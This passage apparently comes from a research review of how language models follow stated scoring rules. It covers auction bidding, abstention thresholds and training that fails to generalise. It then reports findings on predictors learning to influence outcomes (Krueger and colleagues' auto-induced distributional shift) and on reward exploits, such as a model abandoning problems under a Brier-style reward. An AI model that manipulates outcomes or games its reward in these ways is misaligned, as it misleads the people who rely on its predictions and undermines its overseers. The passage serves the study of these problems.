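GPT-4o bid 82% of its value under first-price rules and 88% under both second- and third-price rules, so it seems to have had a habit of bidding low whatever the rule. The newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 bid their values almost exactly. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the same rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids, GPT-5 still bid honestly, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, largely because it often worked out the best strategy for a first-price auction instead.

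Models have been less responsive to stated penalties for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models abstained about as rarely as they did with small penalties. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Answering only when its stated confidence met the best cutoff would have raised this to −0.09. Always abstaining would have earned 0, so its stated confidence was also too high.

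*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a high rate of abstention can be misleading. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. In some prompts, he also told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

| Stated threshold | Abstained, ordinary prompt | Abstained, with the extra instruction |
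|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra instruction had a large effect, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 never increased average abstention. The models' uncertainty about their own knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because in a separate test Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Neither paper tests the strongest models of late 2026.

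### Training that doesn't carry over

A model can also learn the right decisions in training without learning the rule behind them. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%.

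Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed the order, with the model answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. When asked for a short reply, however, it still answered 93% of questions at 0.75. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which earned a positive average score at the unseen threshold of 0.75, though Moon ran this only once. Moon trained the models on examples of good decisions rather than with a reward. As described earlier, He and colleagues did get a model to abstain more at higher thresholds using reinforcement learning.

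### Influence that training doesn't directly reward

Developers can train a predictor without computing how its predictions change the outcomes, so that no gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) favors influencing them. Hudson lists four ways the model could come to influence outcomes anyway. As described earlier, a model that learns from historical data may account for its own influence once deployed. A model may also search among possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to search. Developers may build powerful models without using gradients. Population-based training or economic competition may also select models that influence outcomes.

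Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does learn it.

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. The agent is trained to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperating would show that it had learned to give up immediate reward for more reward later, which here stands in for influencing the world to get better scores later.

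Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. Cooperation was more common when selection happened more often. It could appear even when agents were selected on their score from a single round, because agents that cooperate in one round have usually cooperated in the previous round too, and so score well.

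Cooperation can also arise without selection. In three of five runs, a single agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated in 80–90% of rounds. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so its estimates mixed up the effect of cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, though it still reached 20% in some small populations.

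Rotation didn't work well in their simulation of a news service, where recommending an article changed readers' interests and their likelihood of returning. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence readers, so it shows that selection can amplify such changes but doesn't measure how large they are in real services.

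### Exploits that training doesn't find

Training can also fail to find behavior that the reward favors but the designer doesn't want. Krueger's ordinary policy-gradient agents had an incentive to cooperate but almost never did. Tan and colleagues' Brier-2 reward led a model to give up on one set of mathematics problems but not on another. Part of the reason may be that the model has to change its answer and its confidence together, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

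Bengio and colleagues' case for safety, described earlier, suggests why some exploits are harder to find than others. If undirected behavior would almost never reach an outcome, a system can reach it reliably only if training gives some signal that the system is getting closer. A model needs little guidance to learn to give up on a question, because it already produces wrong answers and only has to attach low confidence to them. A plan that requires thousands of coordinated false predictions is much harder to find by accident.

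An exploit that training has missed so far may still appear in a longer run. An output that occurs on average once in a million samples is almost certain to appear among 10 million. Training may not reinforce it after one appearance, but is more likely to if the reward is large.
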